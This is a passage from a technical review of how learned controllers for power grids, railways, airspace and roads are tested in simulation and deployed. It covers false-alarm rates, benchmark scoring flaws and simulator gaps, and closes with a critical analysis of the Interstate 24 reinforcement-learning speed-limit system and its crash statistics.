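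*TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) uses slowing recovery to decide when to make predictions. Its model applies what it learned from fusion plasmas to power grids, and it makes predictions only where the statistics suggest that a disturbance is building up inside the grid. This can make the predictions more reliable, but it may exclude sudden faults, so the operator needs another form of protection against them.

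### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a margin for its next prediction. Suppose a model forecasts the highest line loading 15 minutes ahead. The engineers collect $n$ forecasts that they did not use for training, subtract each forecast from the loading that followed, and sort the differences. To be right with probability at least $1-\alpha$, they take the difference in position

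$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

from the smallest and add it to each new forecast. With 99 past forecasts and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th difference. If it is 0.06, a forecast of 0.92 becomes an upper bound of 0.98.

The guarantee holds for any model because a poor model gets a wider margin. But it assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the past and new cases is equally likely. If so, the new difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old ones, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90.

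Grid data break this assumption because successive readings resemble each other, weather changes with the season, and a retrained controller puts the grid in different states. A margin based on winter forecasts may be too small for a stormy spring. Engineers can keep updating the margin from recent errors, but an update can come too late to prevent an overload.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90 per cent is an average over all moments. A bound could be wrong at every moment that precedes a failure and still be correct 90 per cent of the time, if those moments make up 1 per cent of the total and the bound is correct for 91 per cent of the rest. The engineers can calculate a separate margin for heavily loaded moments, but only if they have enough past cases of heavy load. A 99 per cent bound requires at least 99 past cases, and consecutive readings from the same afternoon do not count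 as independent cases.

### Why most alarms would be false

Half the cases in Lehna and colleagues' study were failures, whereas in operation failures are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of moments that precede a failure. Sensitivity is the share of those moments that raise an alarm, and specificity is the share of all other moments that do not. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}.$$

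The study does not report sensitivity and specificity separately, but suppose both are 87 per cent, which is consistent with the published accuracy. If half of all moments precede a failure, 87 per cent of alarms are true. If only 1 per cent do, about 6 per cent of alarms are true (0.0087 / (0.0087 + 0.1287)).

One decision every five minutes amounts to 288 decisions a day. About three of these precede a failure, and the predictor catches 2.5 of them on average. The other 285 produce about 37 false alarms. For half of all alarms to be true, the specificity would have to exceed 99 per cent.

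The real number of false alarms may be lower. Lehna and colleagues took their survival cases from moments of high loading, and quiet moments should be easier to classify. False alarms also tend to come in runs, so the 37 may be only a few separate incidents. But 1 per cent is a very high rate for a real grid, equivalent to about four failures a week if each failure has five warning steps. With one failure in ten years, only about one alarm in 31,000 would be true. This accuracy is therefore too low for a blackout predictor to be of much use, but it might be acceptable for a more common problem, such as a controller that fails to clear an overload.

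The balanced training data also distort the probabilities that a model produces. A correction multiplies the odds of failure by $\pi/(1-\pi)$, which is 1/99 when 1 per cent of moments precede a failure. A score of 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, then corresponds to odds of 1 to 11 and a true probability of about 8 per cent. A score of 99 per cent corresponds to only 50 per cent. (The correction assumes that the survival cases are typical, which those in this study are not.)

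The rules of a 2021 L2RPN contest discouraged needless alarms. An agent that expected trouble could alert the operator, but it had to indicate which part of the grid was at risk. Each alarm used some of an attention budget that refilled slowly, so an agent that raised alarms constantly soon ran out. To score well, an agent had to raise alarms early enough before a failure for the operator to respond.

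Suppose a budget allows an average of three calls a day. The predictor in the example would produce about 40 alarms a day, so the designer would have to raise its threshold until the specificity reached about 99 per cent, and it would then miss more failures. Such a budget is a good way to compare agents in tests. A strict limit would be dangerous in live operation, because an agent that had used up its calls on false alarms could not report a real emergency.

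### Choosing a threshold and an action

The right threshold depends on what the alarm sets in motion. Let $p$ be the corrected probability of failure, $L$ the loss if it happens, $c$ the cost of an action, and $q$ the chance that the action prevents the failure. Acting is worthwhile on average if

$$p\,q\,L > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{qL}.$$

A false alarm costs $c$, and a missed failure costs the $qL$ that the action would have saved on average. The lead time enters through $q$, which is zero if the action takes longer than the time left. The following figures are invented, with a loss of €1 million per failure:

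| Action | Time needed | Cost | Chance of preventing failure | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the fallback controller | Seconds | €500 | 20% | 0.25% |
| Redispatch power stations | 7 minutes | €5,000 | 80% | 0.63% |
| Cut some load | 1 minute | €200,000 | 90% | 22% |

If the predictor gives a 1 per cent probability of failure 25 minutes ahead, redispatch is the best choice. It saves €8,000 on average and costs €5,000, while the fallback controller saves €2,000 and costs €500. If the same warning comes only five minutes ahead, redispatch is too slow, so the operator should switch to the fallback controller. If the probability is 30 per cent with five minutes' warning, cutting load is best, with an average net gain of €70,000, against €59,500 for the fallback controller.

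A single threshold for all three actions would therefore be wrong. Designers also need to measure lead time separately for each failure. If a predictor detects nine out of ten failures, but detects six of them only five minutes ahead, redispatch can prevent at most three.

Different warnings call for different responses, which engineers can agree on in advance:

| Warning | Time usually available | Response |
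|---|---|---|
| Equipment readings deteriorate | Days to months | Inspect or repair; until then, plan as if the equipment were out of service |
| Security assessment finds a dangerous event | Minutes to hours | Redispatch, switch or connect reactors before the event happens |
| Oscillations die out more slowly | Minutes | Reduce transfers, after checking the effect on voltage |
| Upper bound on line loading exceeds the limit | The forecast period | Simulate remedies and prepare the cheapest that works |
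| Input is unfamiliar | Until the next decision | Use the fallback controller and check the sensors |
| Learned controller is likely to fail | 5 to 25 minutes | Block its switching actions and let the operator choose a remedy |
| Relays begin to disconnect power stations | Seconds | Rely on automatic voltage control and protection |

Successful responses to alarms make the alarm thresholds harder to check later. If the operator redispatches generation after an alarm and no blackout follows, the record looks the same as it would for a false alarm. Raising the threshold based on such records could remove alarms that prevent failures. Engineers can reduce this problem by replaying each alarm in a simulator without the response, but the result depends on how well the simulator matches the grid.

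## Testing the controller in simulation

In the Iberian blackout, the grid collapsed 84 seconds after the first small generators dropped out. Grid2Op, the simulator used in most research on learned transmission control, calculates the state of the grid every five minutes. The whole collapse would fit within one step, so a controller can pass every Grid2Op test without being tested on such an event.

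### What the simulators leave out

Grid2Op solves the power-flow equations, which give the currents and voltages after the grid has settled. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), who built the multi-agent test tasks in *MARL2GRID-TR* on Grid2Op, note that the simulator omits fast transients and the detailed behaviour of inverters and protection. Grid2Op therefore cannot show generators falling out of step, an oscillation between regions or a voltage that rises within seconds. Van der Sar and colleagues note that in the L2RPN contests the simulator itself controls voltage and balances generation with demand, so the contests do not test an agent on either task.

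The railway simulator Flatland is suited to studying train order and deadlock. However, its basic version does not model missed passenger connections, and it lets a train stop within one time step, whereas a real train may need a kilometre.

BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology, calculates flight paths from models of aircraft performance and wind. A simulated aircraft starts to carry out a command at once, but a real pilot has to hear it, read it back and enter it. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers 2.5 nautical miles, half the usual separation, in 20 seconds. A test of conflict resolution should therefore add a realistic delay to each command.

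SUMO, a traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center, moves each road vehicle separately, usually once a second. Its simulated drivers keep a safe distance by default, so testers can learn little from it about crashes. By default, SUMO also takes any vehicle that has been stuck for 300 seconds off the road and puts it back further along its route. This clears some traffic jams, so a signal controller that locks up a junction can still achieve a respectable travel time. Testers should count these removals or switch them off.

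### Overloads, blackouts and the L2RPN score

At each step, Grid2Op applies any random event, such as a line failure, then carries out the agents' actions, updates waiting times and planned maintenance, and solves the power flow. It also disconnects lines that have been overloaded for too long. The Grid2Op documentation gives a default tolerance of two steps, after which the line stays out for ten steps, or 50 minutes. Marchesini and colleagues' multi-agent tasks allow three steps, so anyone comparing results has to check this setting. A much larger overload disconnects the line immediately. In an example from the documentation, a line with a limit of 150 disconnects as soon as its flow reaches 300.

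The ten-minute rule is a crude model of how a conductor heats. Heating grows with the square of the current, so a line at 1.9 times its limit produces about 3.5 times as much heat as one at 1.01, yet the rule allows both ten minutes. The count also restarts when the loading falls below the limit. An agent could therefore run a line at 1.5 times its limit for ten minutes, at 0.99 for five, and repeat this all day without a disconnection, although a real line would overheat. Testers should record by how much and for how long each line exceeded its limit.

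By default, a run ends in failure if any load or generator loses its connection, or if the grid splits. Cutting off one town therefore counts the same as a national blackout, although a real operator might cut off the town to save the rest of the grid. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, version 1.11.0 can let a run continue after an agent disconnects a load or generator if users turn this option on.

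The L2RPN score is based on the cost of operating the grid, including a charge for every step after a blackout. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) describes the score as linearly interpolated by cost between four reference points for the same scenario: 100 for ideal operation with minimal losses, 80 for a safe finish without overloads, 0 for taking no action, and −100 for an immediate blackout. The test set has 24 one-week scenarios, according to Marot's slides on the contests (2022).

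Suppose the four costs for one week are €1.0 million, €1.2 million, €5.2 million and €9.1 million. An agent runs the grid cheaply for six days and then blacks it out for the seventh, at a total cost of €2.2 million. Its score is

$$80 \times \frac{5.2 - 2.2}{5.2 - 1.2} = 60.$$

If the agent does this in six of the 24 weeks and scores 90 in the others, it averages 82.5. An agent that finishes every week safely at the reference cost averages 80 and ranks lower. The score is reasonable for a contest, but an operator should look first at the number of failed weeks.

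### A sequence of tests

The tests below go from the easiest conditions to the hardest. A controller that fails an early test must be redesigned before the later ones are worth running.

| Test | What to measure | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days from every season | Failed runs, size and duration of overloads, cost, number of switching actions | Tuned rules, and a search over the same list of actions |
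| Loss of each element in turn | Share of losses after which the grid returns within limits in time | The operator's present contingency analysis and remedies |
| Rare weather and demand | Worst run, amount of load cut | Optimisation with the same forecast |
| Faulty or missing sensors | Performance compared with correct data | The fallback controller with the same faults |
| Falsified data | Time to detection, harm done before it | The fallback controller with the usual data checks |
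| Changed network | Performance before any retraining | A search that uses the updated network model |
| Deliberate adversary | Worst result found for a stated size of disturbance | The existing controller against an adversary trained on it |

Taking no action is a useful reference in all seven tests, but it is too weak to be the main baseline. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), who developed the single-agent benchmark *RL2Grid* with several grid operators, report that engineers still disagree about how often breakers can operate without wearing out, so the number of switching actions belongs in the first row.

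Random outages are a poor substitute for the second test because they miss many lines. If an opponent removes one random line a day for 24 weeks on the 118-bus grid, an average of about 75 of the 186 lines never fail. Marot's slides describe a robustness contest in which the opponent could attack only ten lines. Marchesini and colleagues recommend in *RL2Grid* that simulators go through every failure. Each failure also has to occur at a difficult time, such as the evening peak, because almost any controller survives a line failure at three in the morning.

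*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) started runs with every combination of one to five lines out on the 14-substation grid, from 20 cases for one line to 15,504 for five. It also raised the loading by 25 per cent and let an opponent disconnect more lines during the run. Without an agent, the survival figure fell from 70.2 with one line out to 0.9 with five, but with the agent it rose from 95.1 to 99.1. Losing more lines should make the task harder, so this result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. The first outages may leave the opponent fewer useful targets, or the test may contain an error. A tester who sees such a pattern should replay individual runs and check the flows by hand.

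The third and sixth tests should include conditions outside the range of the training data. In another contest that Marot describes, agents trained on energy mixes from 1 to 3 times a base level and were then tested on mixes of 1.7, 2.2, 2.7 and 3.2, so only the last was outside the training range. To change the network, the tester can add a line, lower a rating or leave a substation in its maintenance configuration. Even a new software version may disrupt a policy, as Lehna and colleagues found when they ran an old contest winner on a newer version of Grid2Op.

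### Faulty sensors and adversaries

A sensor fault changes what the controller observes but not the network itself. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested grid agents by using programs they call perturbation agents to alter what the controller receives from Grid2Op. These changes imitate either natural faults or deliberate attacks.

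Good results with noisy sensors are no evidence of security against falsified data, so random faults and falsified data need separate tests. Falsified data can do much more harm than random faults of the same size, because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose a policy prefers action A to action B by a margin that depends on 100 readings, each with a weight of 0.02 or −0.02. If each reading is wrong by one unit in a random direction, the margin typically shifts by $0.02 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.2$. An adversary that chooses the directions can shift it by $0.02 \times 100 = 2$. With a margin of 1, the policy would almost always choose correctly under random faults and always choose wrongly under attack.

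An adversarial test shows only the worst case the adversary found. If the adversary had little training or could alter only a few inputs, the controller may look stronger than it is. The test report should state which inputs the adversary could change, by how much, and how long it trained. The test should cover the whole system, including the data checks and the fallback controller, because an operator would not connect the policy to the grid without them.

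### Recovery and the AI4REALNET protocol

AI4REALNET has written a common test plan (deliverable D4.1) for its grid, railway and airspace agents. *Evaluation and test protocols* says the project will produce all its results in two validation campaigns. The plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS. Some indicators cover the people who work with the agents, including their workload and trust. Scalability indicators measure how well an agent performs as the network grows, for example whether it still decides in time on a grid ten times as large.

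Two others, robustness and resilience, are easy to confuse. Robustness is how little a disturbance affects the controller. Tjhay and colleagues measure it through the loss of reward and the stability of the agent's behaviour. Resilience is how well performance recovers afterwards. A simple measure of the latter is the area between normal and actual performance,

$$A = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \bigl(P_{\text{normal}}(t) - P(t)\bigr)\,dt,$$

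where $t_0$ is the start of the disturbance and $t_1$ the time when performance is normal again.

Suppose two railway dispatching agents each normally keep 90 per cent of trains on time. After a fault, agent A's figure drops at once to 30 per cent but returns steadily to normal within ten minutes. Agent B's drops at once to only 70 per cent but takes two hours to recover steadily. The area between the normal level and the performance curve is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 for A and ½ × 20 × 120 = 1,200 for B. B is more robust, but A is more resilient. A might be preferable on the railway, but on a power grid a short, deep drop might mean that a line has already tripped, so the tester would also have to limit how far performance may drop.

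CORDIS gives no pass marks for the indicators, so an operator has to set them before the test. Otherwise, a reader could easily overlook two bad results among 60 good ones, and those two may be the ones that matter.

### Results on recent benchmarks

The two benchmarks led by Marchesini give the broadest picture of standard learning algorithms on Grid2Op. The figures below are the average share of an episode that the grid survived. An episode lasts 28 days on the two smaller grids:

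| Grid and task | No action | Best learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, switching, one agent | not given | 99% |
| 14 substations, switching, several agents | 18% | 79% |
| 36 substations with random outages, switching, one agent | not given | 29% |
| 118 substations with random outages, switching, one agent | not given | 28% |
| 118 substations, redispatch and curtailment, several agents | 29% | 58% |
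| 118 substations, redispatch and curtailment, one agent | 29% | 67% |

If failed runs end halfway through on average, the best figure, 99 per cent survival, means that 2 per cent of 28-day runs end in a blackout, or about one blackout every four years, even on a tiny grid without random outages. The agent also chose from only 50 preselected actions and did nothing whenever every line was below 95 per cent of its limit. The single-agent switching results come from the end of training, while Marchesini and colleagues tested the others on two years of data.

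The idle rule raised survival from 74 to 99 per cent in the single-agent benchmark, but in the multi-agent benchmark survival fell to about 20 per cent. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the rule left the agents too few chances to practise switching together. On the 118-bus grid, the best multi-agent method also failed at switching. They found that this was partly because an action that relieved an agent's own region often overloaded a line far away.

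In Marchesini and colleagues' single-agent tests, agents trained under a limit on overloads had more severe overloads than unconstrained agents. In the multi-agent tests on the 14-substation grid, agents trained under such a limit survived for only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent with no action.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, got better results from constraints in a different task. Their agent decides every half hour which of 54 power stations to run on a 118-bus grid, and at what output. They compared PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with a version that uses an adaptive multiplier:

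| Agent | Cost per day | Overload rate, normal | Line limits cut to 85% | Demand up 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | £1.58 million | 36% | 49% | 41% |
| PPO with multiplier | £3.50 million | 6% | 16% | 9% |

The multiplier also eliminated reserve shortfalls, which the plain agent had in 7 per cent of cases. But the safer agent costs more than twice as much as the plain one. It also costs more than a simple rule that starts the cheapest power stations first (£2.89 million), although that rule ignores line limits. An overload rate of 6 per cent in normal conditions is still far from acceptable for a transmission grid.

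These benchmarks test common algorithms, most of which run without simulating each action or using a conventional optimiser. The hybrid controllers that win contests do better, so the benchmark results are not an upper limit on what learning can contribute. However, the results show that a learned policy without simulation or an optimiser is not close to operating safely on a grid of realistic difficulty.

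### How many weeks without failure are enough

Suppose a controller has a probability $p$ of causing a blackout in any week. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent weeks is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true rate were higher than that, a run of $n$ weeks without failure would have been less than 5 per cent likely.

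| Weeks without failure | Upper bound per week | Failures could still be as frequent as |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (the L2RPN test set) | 12% | One every 8 weeks |
| 104 | 2.8% | One every 8 months |
| 520 | 0.6% | One every 3 years |
| 1,560 | 0.19% | One every 10 years |

A tester therefore needs about 1,560 weeks, or 30 years, of simulated operation without failure to show that blackouts occur less than once in ten years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 2,470 weeks. Short episodes also make slow failures harder to detect. Malik's runs stop after 200 steps, which is less than a full day, so a controller that gradually drains its batteries could pass them all.

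Computing time isn't the obstacle. Pan and colleagues run the whole simulation on a graphics processor and report about 54,000 steps per second for the power station task, with 4,096 copies running in parallel. At that rate, 1,560 weeks of half-hour steps take about ten seconds. Fabrizio and colleagues reported 0.11 seconds per step on the smallest Grid2Op grid, so 1,560 weeks of five-minute steps would take about four days there on one processor.

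Independence is harder to achieve. Thirty repetitions of the same year with different random outages do not count as 30 independent years, because every repetition has the same heatwave and the same windless fortnight. A weather generator can produce new years, but only with the extremes its designers included. Choosing the best of several controllers can also make the test result misleading. Suppose engineers train ten versions that each fail in 1 per cent of weeks, and test each for 100 weeks. The chance that at least one version passes without a failure is 99 per cent. The engineers therefore need to test the chosen version again on new scenarios, and if they retrain it, they have to start the count again from zero.

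Testing more of the dangerous weeks can save effort. If failures were possible only in the 2 per cent of weeks that combine high demand with a major outage, 32 such weeks without failure would be enough, because 0.02 × 3/32 is about 0.0019. But the engineers would need separate evidence that the other 98 per cent of weeks are safe, and they would have to know that dangerous weeks make up 2 per cent of the total and not 5.

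All these bounds apply only to the simulated grid. If the real grid has a voltage collapse every 20 years but the simulator cannot produce one, no collapse will appear even in a million simulated weeks.

### Hardware in the loop

A simulated controller receives every measurement instantly and always finishes its calculation in time. Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with real equipment. A fast computer simulates the grid in steps of perhaps 50 microseconds and turns the resulting voltages and currents into electrical signals like those from real sensors. The control device under test receives these signals and sends back commands, which the computer applies to the simulated grid. In a more demanding version, an amplifier supplies a real inverter at full power.

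Such a test can reveal a reversed sign, a wrong unit, a lost message or a slow processor. In the earlier example of two inverters, the gain had to stay below 5.5 without delay and below 1.7 with a delay of two steps. Suppose the inverters act every 100 milliseconds, and the test shows that filtering and communication take 120 milliseconds. Each measurement then arrives too late for the next step and is used at the one after, when it is two steps old. A gain of 5, which was stable in a simulation without delay, would make the real voltages oscillate.

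The same method works for roads and railways. Engineers can connect a real signal controller to SUMO and find out which of the agent's phase changes the controller's built-in rules reject, or connect a real interlocking to simulated trains. But the simulation has to run in real time because the equipment does, so simulating 1,560 weeks would take 30 years. Hardware tests are therefore suited to finding faults in timing and connections, while fast simulation is better for looking for rare combinations of events.

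### The gap between simulator and network

Some differences between the simulator and the real network are known in advance. Marchesini and colleagues list several for transmission grids in *RL2Grid*. Real grids have hundreds or thousands of buses, and the demand and generation data in Grid2Op are synthetic. Real operators also cannot connect every element to every busbar, so a policy may depend on a configuration that the real substation cannot form. Pan and colleagues warn that good results on their benchmark do not guarantee safe operation.

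Training can make an ordinary modelling error more harmful, because it favours actions that the error makes look better than they are. Suppose 1,000 switching actions would all lead to a real loading of 1.00, leaving no margin, and the simulator's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 0.935 on average, so a policy that picks this action appears to leave a margin of 6.5 per cent. The effect grows with the number of actions.

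Testers can reduce the problem by checking the policy in a simulator it was not trained in, preferably one that includes the fast dynamics. They can also vary the uncertain quantities, such as line impedances, delays and drivers' reaction times, and report the worst result instead of the average. If a policy works only with the exact values from training, it is probably exploiting them.

Replaying recorded days is a more direct check. Engineers enter the measured demand, generation and switching actions into the simulator and compare the simulated flows with the recorded ones. However, the records cover only the configurations that operators have used. A learned controller is attractive partly because it finds configurations that people have not tried, and there are no measurements to check the simulator against in those configurations.

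## Moving from simulation to live operation

On 8 March 2024, a learned policy began choosing the speed limits on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues developed the system at Vanderbilt University for the state's transport department, which operates the road. Their paper, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), describes it as the first of its kind on a real road. The team and the department have both published evaluations, which together document the whole process from simulation to live control.

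### From eight simulated signs to 67 real ones

All 67 agents share one policy, and each observes five numbers. Four are the speed and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle is in front of the sensor) at its own radar sensor, which usually stands just downstream of the sign, and the same two readings for the next sign upstream. The fifth is the limit chosen for the next sign downstream. Every 30 seconds, starting with the sign furthest downstream, each agent in turn picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour.

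*MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced the three terms of the reward. They penalise high speed limits in congested traffic, favour a gradual reduction in speed before a queue, and favour high limits when traffic flows freely.

The researchers trained the agents in TransModeler, which simulates each vehicle separately. Eight agents, half a mile apart, controlled a seven-mile stretch leading to a busy on-ramp. Heavy traffic created a queue in the first simulated hour, and the researchers halved the traffic in the second, which let the queue clear. They assumed that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs, although a driver who obeys also slows the cars behind.

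They then ran the same policy, without further training, on a simulated 17-mile stretch with 34 signs, several bottlenecks and different rates of compliance. In these simulations their safety measure improved by 63.4 per cent compared with no control.

After adding masking and safety guards, the team started an open-loop trial on 1 January 2024, in which the policy received live sensor data and the software recorded its choices without showing them on the signs. Each new version of the software now spends about a month in such a trial. Engineers then connect it to the control centre's traffic management software for acceptance tests and check its responses against a list. A version that passes takes control of the signs, and engineers use a copy at Vanderbilt to help find faults.

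### How the guards change a sequence of signs

The neural network's output passes through four fixed rules before it reaches the signs. Let $V_{i-1}$ be the limit intended for the next sign downstream, and let $f(v)$ be the measured traffic speed rounded up to a multiple of 10.

1. The step-down mask removes every choice above $V_{i-1}+10$, because US rules allow a drop of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next when traffic is slowing. Increases have no such limit.
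2. Speed matching keeps the limit close to the actual speed of traffic. If the policy chooses 30, the guard replaces it with $\min(V_{i-1}+10, f(v))$. If the policy chooses 70 while occupancy is high, the guard replaces it with $f(v)$. Both results must stay between 30 and 70.
3. The maximum-speed guard lowers any limit above the sign's own maximum. Most signs have a maximum of 70, but some have 65 or 55, and staff can set a lower one during roadworks.
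4. Bounce correction deals with a single sign that would show a higher limit than both its neighbours. It lowers that sign to the higher of the two neighbouring limits.

The fourth rule differs between publications. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the lower neighbouring limit in the formula, so anyone reusing the method should check the published code.

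Suppose drivers pass signs A to F in that order on their way into a queue. Sign A has a maximum of 55 and the others have 70. The speeds below are invented:

| Sign | Traffic speed | Choices left by the mask | Policy's choice | After speed matching | After maximum | Posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 30–60 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| B | 58 | 30–50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 33 | 30–60 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
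| D | 48 | 30–50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| E | 36 | 30–40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| F | 27 | 30–70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The calculation starts at F. Because F shows 30, E may show at most 40 and D at most 50. At C the policy chooses 30, but traffic is moving at 33, so speed matching raises the limit to 40. D would now show 50 between two signs showing 40, so bounce correction lowers it to 40. Drivers therefore see limits of 55, 50, 40, 40, 40 and 30.

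The order in which the guards run matters. Suppose traffic is light, the policy chooses 70 everywhere, and staff have set one sign's maximum to 50 for roadworks. The mask compares 70 with 70 and allows the limits. The maximum-speed guard then lowers one sign to 50, so drivers would meet a 20 mph drop unless the control centre's software caught it when checking the limits again before posting them. Engineers should therefore test the final output of all the guards together.

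These rules need only a few comparisons per sign, whereas a check on a transmission grid has to simulate power flows. The rules check only whether the limits are legal and make sense to drivers, not whether they will prevent crashes.

### How often the policy decided alone

Zhang and colleagues examined 34 million decisions from the first six months. The figures are the percentage of decisions that no guard changed after the mask:

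| Direction and time | All signs | Only signs with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3 | 98.4 |
| Westbound, morning peak | 78.4 | 93.0 |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4 | 97.6 |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 84.4 | 86.5 |

The developers' anniversary notice, CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, advertises "98% effectiveness" without mentioning that the figure excludes signs with lower maximum speeds. Excluding them is partly reasonable, because a sign with a maximum of 55 mph overrides the policy whenever the road is clear and the policy chooses 70 mph, and those overrides don't show that the policy chose badly.

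The time of day is a bigger problem for the 98 per cent figure, because for much of the day the road is clear and 70 is the obvious choice. In the eastbound peak, when the choice is harder, the guards changed about one decision in seven even at signs with the normal maximum. Choices also count as the policy's own when the mask has already removed some of the options. In the example above, the guards overrode the policy at A, C and D, but the policy would get full credit for B although the mask had removed 60 and 70.

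### Warnings compared with the earlier rules

Before the learned policy, a rule-based program set the speed limits from measured traffic speeds. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, when the learned policy controlled the signs and the rules ran open-loop on the same radar data. They judged both using traffic speeds from a dense network of cameras along four miles of the road.

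A driver needed a warning if traffic fell below 30 mph before the next sign. The learned policy showed 30 mph in 88.6 per cent of these cases, compared with 74.4 per cent for the rules. The published "14%" improvement is therefore 14 percentage points, and the share of missed warnings fell by more than half. False warnings, after which traffic never slowed to 40 mph, made up 1.6 per cent of the policy's warnings and 1.7 per cent of those from the rules.

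This is the best evidence for the learned policy because both controllers faced the same traffic. But it covers only seven westbound signs in one month, and it shows how well the limits matched the traffic but not how drivers reacted.

The choice of sensor affected the result almost as much as the choice of controller. When the researchers judged the policy with the same radar data it had used to make decisions, its success rate appeared to be 98 per cent. Measured by cameras, the rate was 88.6 per cent, and it rose to 94 per cent when they gave the policy camera data as input. An operator should therefore judge a controller with sensors that the controller does not use, and check whether better sensors would help more than a new policy.

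The policy also reacted sooner to unexpected congestion, such as a queue behind a crash. Zhang and colleagues marked 546 such events by hand. The rules took 2.15 minutes on average to respond, and the policy took about half a minute, 75 per cent less. The control centre's records began more than nine minutes after the congestion did. Some staff now use an unexpected drop in the limits as a cue to check nearby cameras.

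### What the crash figures can support

Zhang and colleagues report falls of 26 per cent in the crash rate and 50 per cent in secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash. Both figures compare the year before variable limits began on 20 June 2023 with the year after. The learned policy controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of that second year. The monthly figures are:

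| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable limits active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Variable limits inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total of the two | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

"Active" means the nearest sign showed less than its maximum. The 26 per cent appears to be the 14 per cent fall plus the 12 per cent rise, so it describes the gap between two trends. The total did not fall, but this could still be a success, because traffic grew by 6.6 per cent and crashes rose by about 19 and 9 per cent on two neighbouring motorways.

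The split between active and inactive is uncertain. No signs were operating in the earlier year, so the researchers ran the algorithm on old sensor data to estimate when they would have been active. If the estimate marked them as active slightly too often, it would move crashes from the inactive row to the active row and produce the same pattern of a fall, a rise and an unchanged total. The difference between 18.4 and 15.8 crashes a month could also be chance. If crashes are independent, a difference that large would arise about one time in eight with no real change. The halving of secondary crashes is too large to be chance alone, but the learned policy ran for only part of the year.

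The transport department's own evaluation separates the phases. Castro and Barbour (2025), in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, compare each phase with the same months of earlier years:

| Phase | All crashes | Rear-end crashes | Serious-injury crashes | Fatal crashes | Westbound travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New signs, June–September 2023 | −18% | −17% | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 | +3% |
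| Rule-based system, September 2023–February 2024 | −1% | 0% | 14 → 17 | 5 → 3 | +2% |
| Learned policy, March–December 2024 | −16% | −23% | 27 → 30 | 9 → 8 | +7% |

Rear-end crashes, which better queue warnings should prevent, fell most under the learned policy. But crashes also fell by 18 per cent in the first phase, before the policy had any control. A presentation by the Tennessee Department of Transportation (2023) reported a 25 per cent fall in the first two months alone. Variable limits can reduce crashes elsewhere too. The US Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports a 22 per cent lower rate of fatal and injury crashes in Virginia.

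Serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 in the learned phase, a change well within chance. The estimated cost of crashes rose by $32 million, which Castro and Barbour attribute mainly to serious injuries. The published counts do not explain this rise, because three more serious-injury crashes at $1.25 million each add less than $4 million, and there was one fewer fatal crash.

Many crashes are also missing from the records, so a change in reporting could look like a change in safety. Over about five months, the control centre's database contained 56 per cent of the crashes that the cameras detected, the database of police reports contained 45 per cent, and 36 per cent were in neither.

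The department never switched the new system off for comparison because it did not want to deprive drivers of it. It could have alternated weekly between the rules and the learned policy, which would have kept variable limits on the road throughout. At the 2024 rate of about 4.3 crashes a day, detecting a 10 per cent difference with reasonable confidence would take about two years, which is a normal length for a road safety study.

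Later publications add little new evidence. The US Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (July 2026) credited the system with a 14 per cent reduction in crashes. That number comes from Castro and Barbour's report, which took it from the Vanderbilt analysis, so the three publications count as one piece of evidence. The crash figures end in December 2024. By the system's first anniversary in March 2025, its developers had counted 70 million decisions and 55 million trips. These counts show that the system kept running, but not that it prevented crashes.

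### Other field uses

An advisory system recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. An open-loop system only records its decisions, and a closed-loop system carries them out. Announcements often blur these differences, so it helps to sort projects by what the software actually controlled:

| Project | Type of use | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits on Interstate 24 | Closed-loop, since March 2024 | Developers and road operator |
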